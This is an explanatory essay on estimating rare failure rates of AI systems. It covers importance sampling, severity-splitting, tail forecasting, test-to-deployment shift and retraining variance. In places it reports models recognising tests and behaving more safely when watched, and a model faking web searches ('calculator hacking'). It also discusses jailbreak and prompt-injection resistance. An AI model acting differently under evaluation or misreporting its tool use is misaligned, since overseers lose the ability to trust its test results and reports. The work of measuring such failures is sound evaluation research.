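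Finding and fixing faults doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 hours after 6,380 hours of testing and 1,054 hours after 74,364 hours. It increased less than fourfold while the total testing time increased nearly twelvefold.

Littlewood and Strigini show that combining testing with other evidence, such as the developer's record, helps less than one might hope. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the observer had no prior view of it, the expected chance that it will succeed next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 10 successes this is 92 percent, so there is still an 8 percent chance that the next product falls short. Even this assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing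 way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

A clean test on top of that record adds confidence only about failures that the test could have found. Suppose there is a 92 percent chance that a new AI system practically never fails and an 8 percent chance that it fails on 0.1 percent of prompts. After 2,000 clean prompts, the chance of the worse case falls to about 1 percent. If the failure rate in the worse case is 0.01 percent instead, the chance of that case falls only from 8 to about 7 percent.

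A mathematical proof that a program is correct can contain mistakes, and it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. Running several independently written versions side by side improves reliability, but by much less than it would if they failed independently, because different teams find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the larger system so that it doesn't need near-perfect software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, for instance, barred engineers from assuming that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which led them to add separate safety mechanisms.

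In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, written two decades later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and faster computers had made far longer tests possible. With longer tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the mechanism that checks the answers can be trusted. For an AI system, that mechanism is the judge. A developer could run 300,000 prompts without a flagged response and report a bound of 0.001 percent, but if the judge can't recognize some kind of harm, the bound doesn't cover failures of that kind.

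### Importance sampling

Researchers have found ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples, but these methods require extra assumptions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing how much a single try can miss. The researchers gave five models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any tricks to get around safety training. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024, answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully when it always chose its most likely next token. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them.

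The 74 percent is the share of requests with at least one failure in 10,000 tries, so it can include requests that almost always get a safe answer. It can also include requests that always get one, because a judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 safe answers would flag 63 percent of those requests at least once. However, a newer model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9 percent with the same judge, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of Llama's figure unless the judge is much less accurate on Llama's answers.

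Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They build an unsafe copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, sample from the copy, and then correct for the difference. For a request $x$, let $P(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$, and $Q(y\mid x)$ the probability that the copy does. Let $h(y)$ equal 1 if the judge calls the answer harmful, and 0 otherwise. With $k$ answers sampled from the copy, the estimate is

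$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(y_i\mid x)}{Q(y_i\mid x)}\,h(y_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the copy once in 10. In the simplest case, each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy, so it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. About 50 of 500 answers from the copy would be harmful. Together they would count as 0.05 failures, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A test of 500 answers from the original model would have about a 95 percent chance of finding no failures.

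The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples of safe and unsafe behavior, record the model's internal activations on each group, and subtract one average from the other. Adding the difference back while the model writes makes harmful answers more likely. This technique is called activation steering.
2. Keep the copy close to the original, by mixing the two models' probabilities for each token or by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. Otherwise, the corrections vary so much that the estimate becomes unstable.
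3. Try different strengths of steering, amounts of mixing and switching points on a tenth of the requests, and choose the combination that should give the steadiest estimates.
4. Sample answers to every request from the chosen copy and apply the formula.

The results generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

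The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. It also relies on the copy failing in the same ways as the original. The estimate is correct on average as long as the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can, but if the copy almost never produces some kind of harmful answer, a few hundred samples will probably miss it and the estimate will be too low. The exact interval formula doesn't apply to these weighted counts, so readers can't use it to detect this problem.

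Each estimate also applies only to one exact wording. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million. A paraphrase with nearly the same meaning raised it to 28 percent.

Ten thousand ordinary samples are too few to check a figure like 1 in 8 million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, addressed this by testing a related method on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as 1 in a billion. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behavior to build the copy, and these may be hard to find. Their own method instead adjusts the model's weights using a smooth score of how close an answer is to the event.

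In the simplest group of events, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for those with probabilities below 1 in 10 million. The estimates were still rough, since with 128 samples each on the smaller model, 95 percent of them typically fell within a factor of about 16 of the truth. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events included particular tokens appearing in the text. The method could perform quite differently on a large model's harmful answers.

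### Working through levels of severity

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones, for systems that outsiders can only send prompts to. The rare event it studies is an extremely long answer, which wastes computing power. The method samples prompts, keeps those that produced the longest answers, generates variations whose answers are at least as long, and repeats. If each completed round keeps the top 10 percent, and the answers to 20 of 100 prompts exceed the target length after two rounds, the estimated probability is $0.1\times0.1\times0.2$, or 0.2 percent. The method produced estimates with as few as 200 evaluations, and the models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

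This requires a behavior that comes in degrees, such as length. A label of "harmful" or "safe" doesn't show which safe answers came close to being harmful. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use, because the prompts come from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary.

### Lower bounds that cannot be wrong by chance

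*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* describes an algorithm that instead searches for harmful answers and adds up their exact probabilities. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at each token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. The algorithm explores the branches that look most likely to lead to harm and adds the probability of each harmful answer it finds to a running total. Since the search never covers the whole tree, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm.

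In one experiment, the algorithm searched a small Llama model's answers to a question about making an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. The search showed that the chance of a harmful answer was at least about 1 in 2.4 million. Ordinary sampling with the same token budget found no harmful answers, and the exact formula gave an upper limit of 5.2 percent on that chance.

The lower bound is certain only if the judge is right, and here the judge was a short list of forbidden terms. The method also assumes that once an answer is harmful, nothing added later, such as a correction, can make it safe. Its main use is to prove that a system can fail and to give developers examples of failures to fix. A very small lower bound is not evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. The upper bound still has to come from random sampling.

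### Forecasting from the riskiest prompts

Extrapolation is the only one of these approaches that tries to predict failures on prompts nobody has tested yet. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, measure the probability of a harmful answer for each prompt in a test, including prompts that have never actually produced one. They then look at how this probability rises among the riskiest prompts. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for many distributions

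$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

when $n$ is large. The researchers estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and continue the curve.

Suppose that only 1 prompt in 100 has more than a 0.03 percent chance of a harmful answer, and only 1 in 1,000 has more than a 1.8 percent chance. Then $-\ln Q(n)$, where $Q(n)$ is the chance that only 1 prompt in $n$ exceeds, has fallen from about 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in $n$, 1 prompt in 10,000 will have more than a 14 percent chance of a harmful answer, and 1 in 100,000 more than a 37 percent chance. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no failures even though a few prompts in a large deployment would regularly get harmful answers.

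Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic models from 2024. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt's probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular harmful answer, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the chance of any harmful answer. Using 30 percent of a set of 7,725 reworded requests, they predicted the worst cases among the rest fairly accurately.

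The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that the ten riskiest prompts are far enough into the tail for the curve to apply. It also needs a probability for each prompt, which a single response can't provide, so the testers in the running example would have to collect many more responses or calculate the probabilities from the model itself. Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts only up to about 1,000 times the size of the test. That range covers a forecast from 2,000 prompts to one day's million, but not to a month's prompts.

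## Carrying the interval from the test to real use

The interval in the running example, 0.11 to 0.65 percent, estimates the failure rate on prompts drawn from the tested pool. Suppose the pool contains only English prompts, and the system gives harmful answers to half of Swahili requests because its safety training included very little Swahili. If 4 percent of real requests are in Swahili, they alone add 2 percentage points to the failure rate in use, so that rate is far above the interval.

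Kaur gives a general version of this counterexample. Let $Q(x)$ be the share of the test pool made up of input $x$, $P(x)$ its share of real use, and $p(x)$, as before, the chance that it gets a harmful response. The two failure rates are

$$r_{\text{test}}=\sum_x Q(x)\,p(x),\qquad r_{\text{use}}=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x).$$

Suppose the system always fails on one group of inputs and never fails on anything else. The failure rate in the test is that group's share of the pool, and the failure rate in use is its share of real requests. The group could make up almost none of the pool and nearly all of the requests, so even a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the rate in use. In September 2026, OpenAI similarly cautioned in its GPT-6 Astra card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

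### The simplest link

To say anything about real use, a reader has to assume something about how $P$ and $Q$ are related. The simplest assumption is that no kind of input is more than $w$ times as common in use as in the test, so $P(x)\le w\,Q(x)$ for every $x$. Then

$$r_{\text{use}}=\sum_x P(x)\,p(x)\;\le\; w\sum_x Q(x)\,p(x)=w\,r_{\text{test}}.$$

The running example's upper limit of 0.65 percent becomes 1.3 percent for real use if $w$ is 2, and 6.5 percent if $w$ is 10. The failure rate in use reaches the bound only if all the failures come from the kinds of input that are $w$ times as common in real use as in the test.

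Each kind of input has to be narrow enough that the system fails on it equally often in the test and in use. "Medical questions" is probably too broad, because the test pool might contain mostly questions about colds while real patients ask about overdoses.

A kind of input that is missing from the pool makes $w$ infinite. A cautious reader can instead assume that every missing input fails. If the missing kinds make up a share $m$ of real use, the bound becomes $w\,r_{\text{test}}+m$. With $w=2$ and 1 percent of requests missing from the pool, the upper limit is 2.3 percent, and nearly half of that comes from the missing requests.

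### A change in who is asking

Suppose a system fails on 0.01 percent of ordinary inputs and 20 percent of hostile ones. If 1 percent of inputs are hostile, the overall failure rate is

$$0.99\times0.01\%+0.01\times20\%\approx0.21\%.$$

If hostile inputs rise to 3 percent, perhaps because someone has posted a new attack online, the overall failure rate rises to about 0.61 percent. At a million responses a day, daily failures rise from 2,100 to 6,100, although the system has not changed. Hostile inputs became three times as common, so $w$ is 3 and the bound is 0.63 percent. The actual rate is close to the bound because hostile inputs cause nearly all the failures.

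A system can realistically fail much more often on hostile inputs than on ordinary ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Cyber jailbreaks are attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking. Some of the answers the models did give may have been useless to an attacker, and the figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the other layers of protection.

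### Reweighting the test

If testers record the category of each prompt, they can recalculate the failure rate for a different mix. Let $\pi_k$ be category $k$'s share of real use and $\hat r_k$ its observed failure rate in the test. The reweighted estimate is

$$\hat r_{\text{use}}=\sum_k \pi_k\,\hat r_k.$$

Suppose 30 of the running example's 2,000 prompts were hostile and all 6 failures came from them. The observed rates are then 20 percent for hostile prompts and zero for the other 1,970. If 3 percent of real requests are hostile, the reweighted rate is $0.03\times20\%$, or 0.60 percent.

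The interval becomes much wider because the estimate now depends heavily on only 30 hostile prompts. One cautious method is to calculate a 97.5 percent interval for each category, weight the endpoints by the category's share of use, and add them, which gives at least 95 percent coverage overall. The hostile rate could plausibly be from 6.6 to 41 percent, and the ordinary rate could be up to 0.22 percent, so the combined interval is about 0.20 to 1.45 percent. A fresh test of 2,000 prompts drawn from the new mix, with 12 failures, would have given an interval of 0.31 to 1.05 percent.

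Testers who expect to reweight can give the risky category a larger share of the test prompts than it has in real use. With 500 hostile prompts, 1,500 ordinary ones, and the same observed rates, the interval would be about 0.5 to 1.0 percent.

The shares are often uncertain. If the operator knows only that between 1 and 3 percent of requests are hostile, the original test supports a range of about 0.07 to 1.45 percent for the failure rate in real use. An outside reader usually has no traffic logs and must guess the shares or rely on the developer's figures.

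Reweighting also can't account for failures in a category that the test left out, just as Angell and colleagues' importance sampling can't count harmful answers that the altered model never gives.

### Real queries and public tests

Public benchmarks can differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur compared the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. One measure of similarity used the distinctive words in each prompt, and another used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The benchmark prompts' similarity to one another averaged 0.18 by the first measure and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to the real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055.

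This is hardly surprising, since requests for help with crimes are bound to resemble one another more than they resemble questions about cooking or code. It confirms that a failure rate on these benchmarks is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary traffic, but it doesn't give a value for $w$ or show which rate is higher.

Kaur also points out that the real queries represent only ordinary use. An attack benchmark could differ greatly from everyday questions and still resemble what real attackers send. Checking that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

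### When the same input gets a different response

So far, the bound has assumed that an input is equally likely to fail in the test and in use. That may be wrong if people use a different system from the one tested, or use it differently. If the failure chance for any input is at most $c$ times as high in use as in the test, the bound becomes $c\,w\,r_{\text{test}}$. Several common differences can make $c$ larger or smaller:

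| Difference from the test | How it may lower the rate | How it may raise the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The operator tells the model to avoid risky topics | The operator asks for a frank or flirtatious character |
| Filters | They block harmful responses | A blocked user may retry on a less safe model |
| Tools | The model can look up facts before answering | Web pages and files can contain hidden attacks |
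| Conversation length | Earlier messages reveal a bad motive | A user leads the model toward harm in small steps |
| Languages | A language in which the model is overcautious may produce more refusals | Safety training may have covered the language poorly |
| Users who adapt to refusals | Some give up or ask for something harmless | Others reword the request until it works |

Filters are often the difference between testing and real use that lowers the failure rate most. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers in the deployed versions of the two larger models, Sol and Terra, that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. The card's tests on difficult conversations were run without such safeguards. Because these protections sometimes block harmless requests, users can retry a prompt on a less capable model, which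 has its own failure rate.

A difference between the test and real use can also work the other way, for example when the system uses tools. OpenAI tested whether the GPT-5.6 models resisted hostile instructions hidden in tool output. Sol scored 1.000 against known attacks through connectors, which link the model to other services, but 0.910 against stronger attacks through search and function calls. A test of simple questions and answers contains no such attacks.

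Small changes in wording can also cause failures. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, reports on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working as agents. The agents often coped with real technical faults, such as a service timing out, yet failed when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning.

Even a single product name can cover several settings and model versions. For its August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the models' lowest reasoning setting, where most usage occurs. This is sensible for estimating the average, but the results may not apply to people who select more reasoning. The July versions also remained in use in some products, including the coding tool Codex.

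### Models that recognize a test

A model may also respond differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, measured how easily GPT-5.2 could tell its own test transcripts from its real conversations. When asked directly, the model classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from each type of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Its reasoning referred to obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

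A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was being evaluated. These appeared in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of samples from two groups of alignment tests, which look for behavior such as deception and cheating, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

Recognizing a test biases the interval only if it changes what the model does. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the internal signal that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to distinguish tests from conversations. The model's rate of misaligned behavior rose from zero to between 1 and 9 percent. The intervention may have disturbed the model in other ways, which could explain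 some of the increase.

If a model behaves more safely whenever it recognizes a test, the observed failure rate will be too low, and reweighting the prompts will not correct it. For instance, if being tested halves the chance of failure on every prompt, $c$ is 2 even when the mix of prompts matches real use. The observed rate could also be too high, if a model treats a dangerous request in a test as a harmless exercise and answers it.

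### Predictions checked against traffic

The best check on any link between a test and real use is to predict a rate and then measure it in real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for several GPT-5 models. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model wrote the next response, and a judge model looked for 20 kinds of bad behavior. After the new model's release, the same judge labeled its real responses.

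For GPT-5.4, the simulated rates came much closer to the real ones than the rates on OpenAI's difficult conversations did. All three columns below give failures per 100,000 responses:

| Category | Difficult conversations | Simulated use | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6,700 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 21,000 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5,700 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violence | 16,900 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
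| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

High rates on the difficult conversations are expected, given how OpenAI selects them. No single factor converts these rates to real ones, which is a more serious problem. The rate on difficult conversations was about 60 times the real rate for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. The two zeros are consistent with the traffic figures, since a small test could easily miss failures that happen about once in 10,000 responses.

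Results on the difficult conversations were also a poor predictor of whether a rate would rise or fall from one model to the next. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they matched the direction of the change in 7, and the simulation's results matched it in 12.

The simulation still made large errors. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the prediction came from about 200,000 simulated responses, roughly the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study, its exact 95 percent interval would have been about 0.3 to 4.4. The real rate was far outside that range because the interval covered only sampling error.

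To find the source of such errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 rewrite responses in its own conversations, so that the mix of requests matched real use. Most of the largest errors remained. They came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, so the worst errors came from $c$, not $w$. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference in how responses were generated, which they have since fixed.

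Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates about as well as simply assuming they would match GPT-5.2's. The simulation was more useful when behavior changed, giving the closer prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The final forecasts in the GPT-5.4 study were also made after the model's release. The team registered its first forecasts before release, then improved the simulation and revised them after release but before looking at the traffic results. The traffic excluded business customers, programmers using the model through its API, and conversations with attachments, so the figures may not apply to those uses.

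OpenAI now publishes such forecasts before release. In the GPT-5.6 card, for example, it predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 responses from Sol would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. It says it has already used insights from these simulations in deployment decisions.

### Joining the interval to other evidence

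A hospital has no such forecast for its own patients, so it will probably combine the test with other studies. Suppose a supplier reports that its filter catches 90 percent of harmful responses. The hospital can't safely multiply the test's upper limit of 0.65 percent by the 10 percent that the filter misses and conclude that at most 0.065 percent of responses will harm patients.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported results do not automatically support the conclusion that someone draws by joining them. The hospital first has to check that the studies concern the same thing. Reynolds proposes comparing five features, which for the running example look like this:

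| Feature | In the test | In the hospital's claim | Evidence that could connect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The tested version | The model with the hospital's instructions, filter and tools | A test of the complete system |
| Population | Prompts from the stated pool | Questions from the hospital's patients | A random sample of patients' questions |
| Conditions | One prompt, one response, fixed settings | Conversations of varying length | Tests of whole conversations |
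| Outcome | The judge's "harmful" label | An answer that doctors consider dangerous | Doctors' labels on the same responses |
| Period | The date of the test | The next six months | Tests at later dates |

Every feature differs, so the hospital needs evidence for each step. Using the same word for two things can hide the gap between them. For example, a reliable source of documents does not guarantee reliable answers about those documents. Reynolds cites a 2025 study of legal research tools that had been advertised by their makers as free of hallucinations (made-up or false statements) because they drew on trusted databases. The study found hallucinations in more than 17 percent of queries to two of the tools.

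The multiplication can fail even when all five features match. Suppose the filter's supplier tested it on harmful responses from several models, all to prompts in the same pool, and it caught 90 percent overall. The hospital needs the figure for its own model:

$$P(\text{harm gets through})=P(\text{harmful response})\times P(\text{filter misses it}\mid\text{harmful, this model}).$$

If this model's failures are mostly fluent answers with a wrong dose, the filter might catch only 40 percent of them. At the observed failure rate of 0.30 percent, harmful answers would get through in 0.18 percent of cases, six times the 0.03 percent expected from the filter's average catch rate. Reynolds also warns against counting related evidence twice. For example, if the supplier trained the filter on labels from the same judge, both results may omit the same kinds of harm.

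This audit is mostly organized common sense, and Reynolds acknowledges that existing theories of test validity can accommodate it. A completed table may still omit the difference that matters most. The audit is useful in practice because it shows the hospital which study to run next.

It is often better to run a new test than to rely on the original one. The hospital could put a random sample of its patients' questions to the complete system and have doctors judge the answers. If 598 independent trials produced no dangerous answers, the 95 percent upper bound would be just under the hospital's limit of 0.5 percent. Reynolds calls this "replacement" because the new result supports the decision without depending on the benchmark. The result would still apply only to that system and to similar patients.

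### What a mismatched test is worth

Almost any test would fail a strict version of this audit, because the released system nearly always differs from the tested one. But a mismatched test can still be informative, and evaluators can sometimes measure how informative it is.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated OpenAI's simulation with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. People use AI differently now, and WildChat's users had agreed to make their conversations public. The predicted rates for recent OpenAI models were still within a factor of about 3 of the real ones on average, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11.

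Readers can use a record like this to widen an interval roughly. If the hospital believed that its test was as closely related to real use as WildChat was to ChatGPT traffic, it could divide the lower limit by 11 and multiply the upper limit by 11. The interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent would become about 0.01 to 7 percent. A failure rate of 20 percent would still be implausible, but the hospital couldn't tell whether the rate was below a limit of 0.5 percent.

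The factor of 11 may not hold for other tests, because it comes from one company's models and a broad sample of conversations. A pool of prompts that testers chose for their difficulty could be much further from real use. The factor also depends on the behavior. In the six categories most connected with tools and longer tasks, such as lying about the results of a tool, the WildChat errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

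For a hospital that can't afford a full test, Reynolds suggests a smaller study of past cases, followed by a trial in which the system works alongside staff without affecting their decisions. The results would support only limited use, such as answering a few common kinds of question with a nurse checking each reply. The hospital would have to treat rare failures and untested kinds of question as unknown.

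## How much retraining and updates change the failure rate

The hospital plans to use its system for six months, but the tested version may not last that long. Suppliers retrain models on newer data, edit their instructions and change the software that runs them, often without changing the product's name. The interval of 0.11 to 0.65 percent applies only to the tested version, so a new version's failure rate can lie outside it even if the original test was flawless.

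A wider confidence interval might cover the new version's failure rate, but choosing the width requires knowing how far the rate is likely to move. Researchers have measured this mainly for the simplest change, retraining the same model in the same way. The effects of changing the data, instructions or serving software are harder to predict.

### One model and the average for its recipe

Let $R$ stand for one run of a training recipe and $p(R)$ for the failure rate of the model it produces. Chance in training makes $p(R)$ vary from run to run around the recipe's average, $\bar p$. A test on $n$ random prompts gives an unbiased estimate of $p(R)$ for the model that the testers ran. If someone uses the same result as an estimate of $\bar p$, its average squared error is

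$$E\left[(\hat p-\bar p)^2\right]=\frac{E[\,p(R)(1-p(R))\,]}{n}+\operatorname{Var}[\,p(R)\,].$$

The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as testers add prompts. The second is the variation between runs, which more prompts do not reduce.

The two targets are easy to confuse. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022) examined a standard way of estimating a predictive model's error. The analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has been tested on. The analyst then usually trains a final model on all the data and treats the average of the ten results as that model's error.

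Bates and colleagues proved that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation average is a better estimate of the average error of models trained on other data sets from the same population than of the final model's error. The cross-validation result depends only on how far the data points lie from the fitted line, while the final model's true error depends on where the line is. In their setting, the two are statistically independent once the inputs are fixed, so an analyst cannot tell from the cross-validation result whether the final model is unusually bad.

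In the running example, by contrast, the testers ran one finished model on fresh prompts, so they learned much less about the training recipe than about that model. Their results suit a hospital that installs the tested weights and keeps them, but a hospital whose supplier retrains the model every month needs the failure rate of a model that hasn't been trained yet.

### Running the same recipe again

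Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on general questions and answers. They repeated each run with five random seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, for a total of 150 checkpoints. They gave every checkpoint 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share that it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, two runs that differed only in their seed had harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82.

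A score near 0.8 on 440 prompts has a 95 percent margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so two tests with separate sets of prompts could differ by several points by chance. But all five models answered the same 440 prompts, so the choice of prompts can't explain the 9-point gap. Randomness in the responses explains some of it, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7. The gap was the largest among many comparisons, so most seeds differed by less.

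A larger experiment varied pretraining and post-training separately. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 collections of pretraining data, the general text from which a model first learns language. For each collection, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining seed. They made two versions of each model by post-training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, using the same examples in a different order for each version. They then collected 20 responses from each of the 150 models to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

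The models differed in how often they failed to refuse, and Chang and colleagues divided the variance in this average rate among three sources:

| Source of the difference | Share of variance (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49 | 12 to 70 |
| Pretraining run | 32 | 16 to 59 |
| Post-training seed | 19 | 11 to 37 |

About half of the variation therefore came from chance in training, although the intervals are wide and the true share could be anywhere from about 30 to 88 percent. The average rate across models was about 53 percent, and a single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's average by 3.44 percentage points. A difference of that size is enough to mislead a developer choosing between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two data collections using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the averages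 of all six models from each.

Retraining changed the average failure rate less than it changed which prompts caused failures. When two models came from the same pretraining run but had different post-training seeds, their failure rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811, and changing the data as well lowered it only to 0.779.

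The most effective attack often changed too. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best stayed the same in 67 percent of pairs of models with different post-training seeds, but in only 27 percent of pairs with different pretraining seeds. So if a supplier blocks the 6 prompts that caused failures in the running example, a retrained model may fail on different ones.

Retraining with the same seed can still produce a different model, because tiny differences in a computer's arithmetic can grow over a long training run. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware, and the resulting models agreed with those from the original run only slightly more than models from a new seed would.

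### Why some behaviors vary more than others

How much a behavior varies between training runs depends partly on whether the training rewards it. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve arithmetic puzzles. They rewarded correct answers but not admissions of failure, which the model had learned to make in earlier training. Across 20 runs of the same recipe, the model solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of its failures that it admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent.

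The admission rate ranged from 19 to 85 percent when the only change was how the software divided each batch of examples, which should make no difference in exact arithmetic. In another test, the researchers resumed training ten separate times from the same half-trained model, and the final rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent. This was the widest spread among eight such tests.

An experiment with a harmless phrase supports the explanation that training had left the behavior loosely specified. When nothing in the prompt determined whether the model should say "Thanks for the question", the phrase's frequency varied from 0 to 90 percent across runs. After training on examples that tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly.

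This suggests that refusals, which developers train directly, may be steadier than behavior that developers only hope will survive training. A failure rate that combines the two could hide a large change in one of them. Capability scores are also a poor check on a retrained model, since all 20 models in the main experiment solved puzzles about equally well.

The share of variation that comes from training also differs between training recipes for the same kind of model. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained five image generators on each of two data sets, one with 1.21 percent unsafe images and one with none, and measured the share of unsafe images each model produced under five generation seeds. Training seeds explained 6 percent of the variance for the first data set and 55 percent for the second.

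The paper's interval for the second recipe's average unsafe rate is 16.7 to 18.8 percent, about as wide as it would be if all 25 measurements were independent. But they came from only five trained models, and measurements of the same model aren't independent, just as ten variants of one template aren't ten independent prompts. Accounting for this widens the interval to roughly 15 to 20 percent. That is still below the first recipe's 21.5 to 22.1 percent, but the evidence for a difference is weaker than the paper's interval suggests.

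### From small models to large ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones most people use, because rerunning a large model's pretraining is too expensive for most researchers. Chang and colleagues cite a project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion parameters, using about 15,000 GPU hours for each. Chang and colleagues' own result held at 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters, but that range is small compared with the gap between their largest model and a frontier model.

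Feng and colleagues found that the admission rate still varied widely across 19 runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Across eight runs of a 32-billion-parameter model, it ranged from 6 to 63 percent by their strictest measure. However, the share of puzzles solved varied more in both of these models than in the small one. Smaller tests with the Gemma and Phi model families did not show the same large spread. The experiments therefore show that reruns can differ a lot and that a developer should measure the difference, but they don't provide a percentage that readers can apply to a commercial system.

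The effect of retraining also depends on which stages are repeated. Suppliers who update a product often keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. In the experiment with 150 models, that would leave only the variation from the post-training seed. The typical difference would then be about 2 percentage points from the average for that pretrained model, instead of 3.44 points from the recipe's average.

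### A prediction interval for the next run

A reader who assumes a value for the variation between training runs can calculate a range for the next run's failure rate. The calculation works best on the logarithm of the failure rate, because a rare failure rate tends to change by factors, such as doubling, and can't fall below zero.

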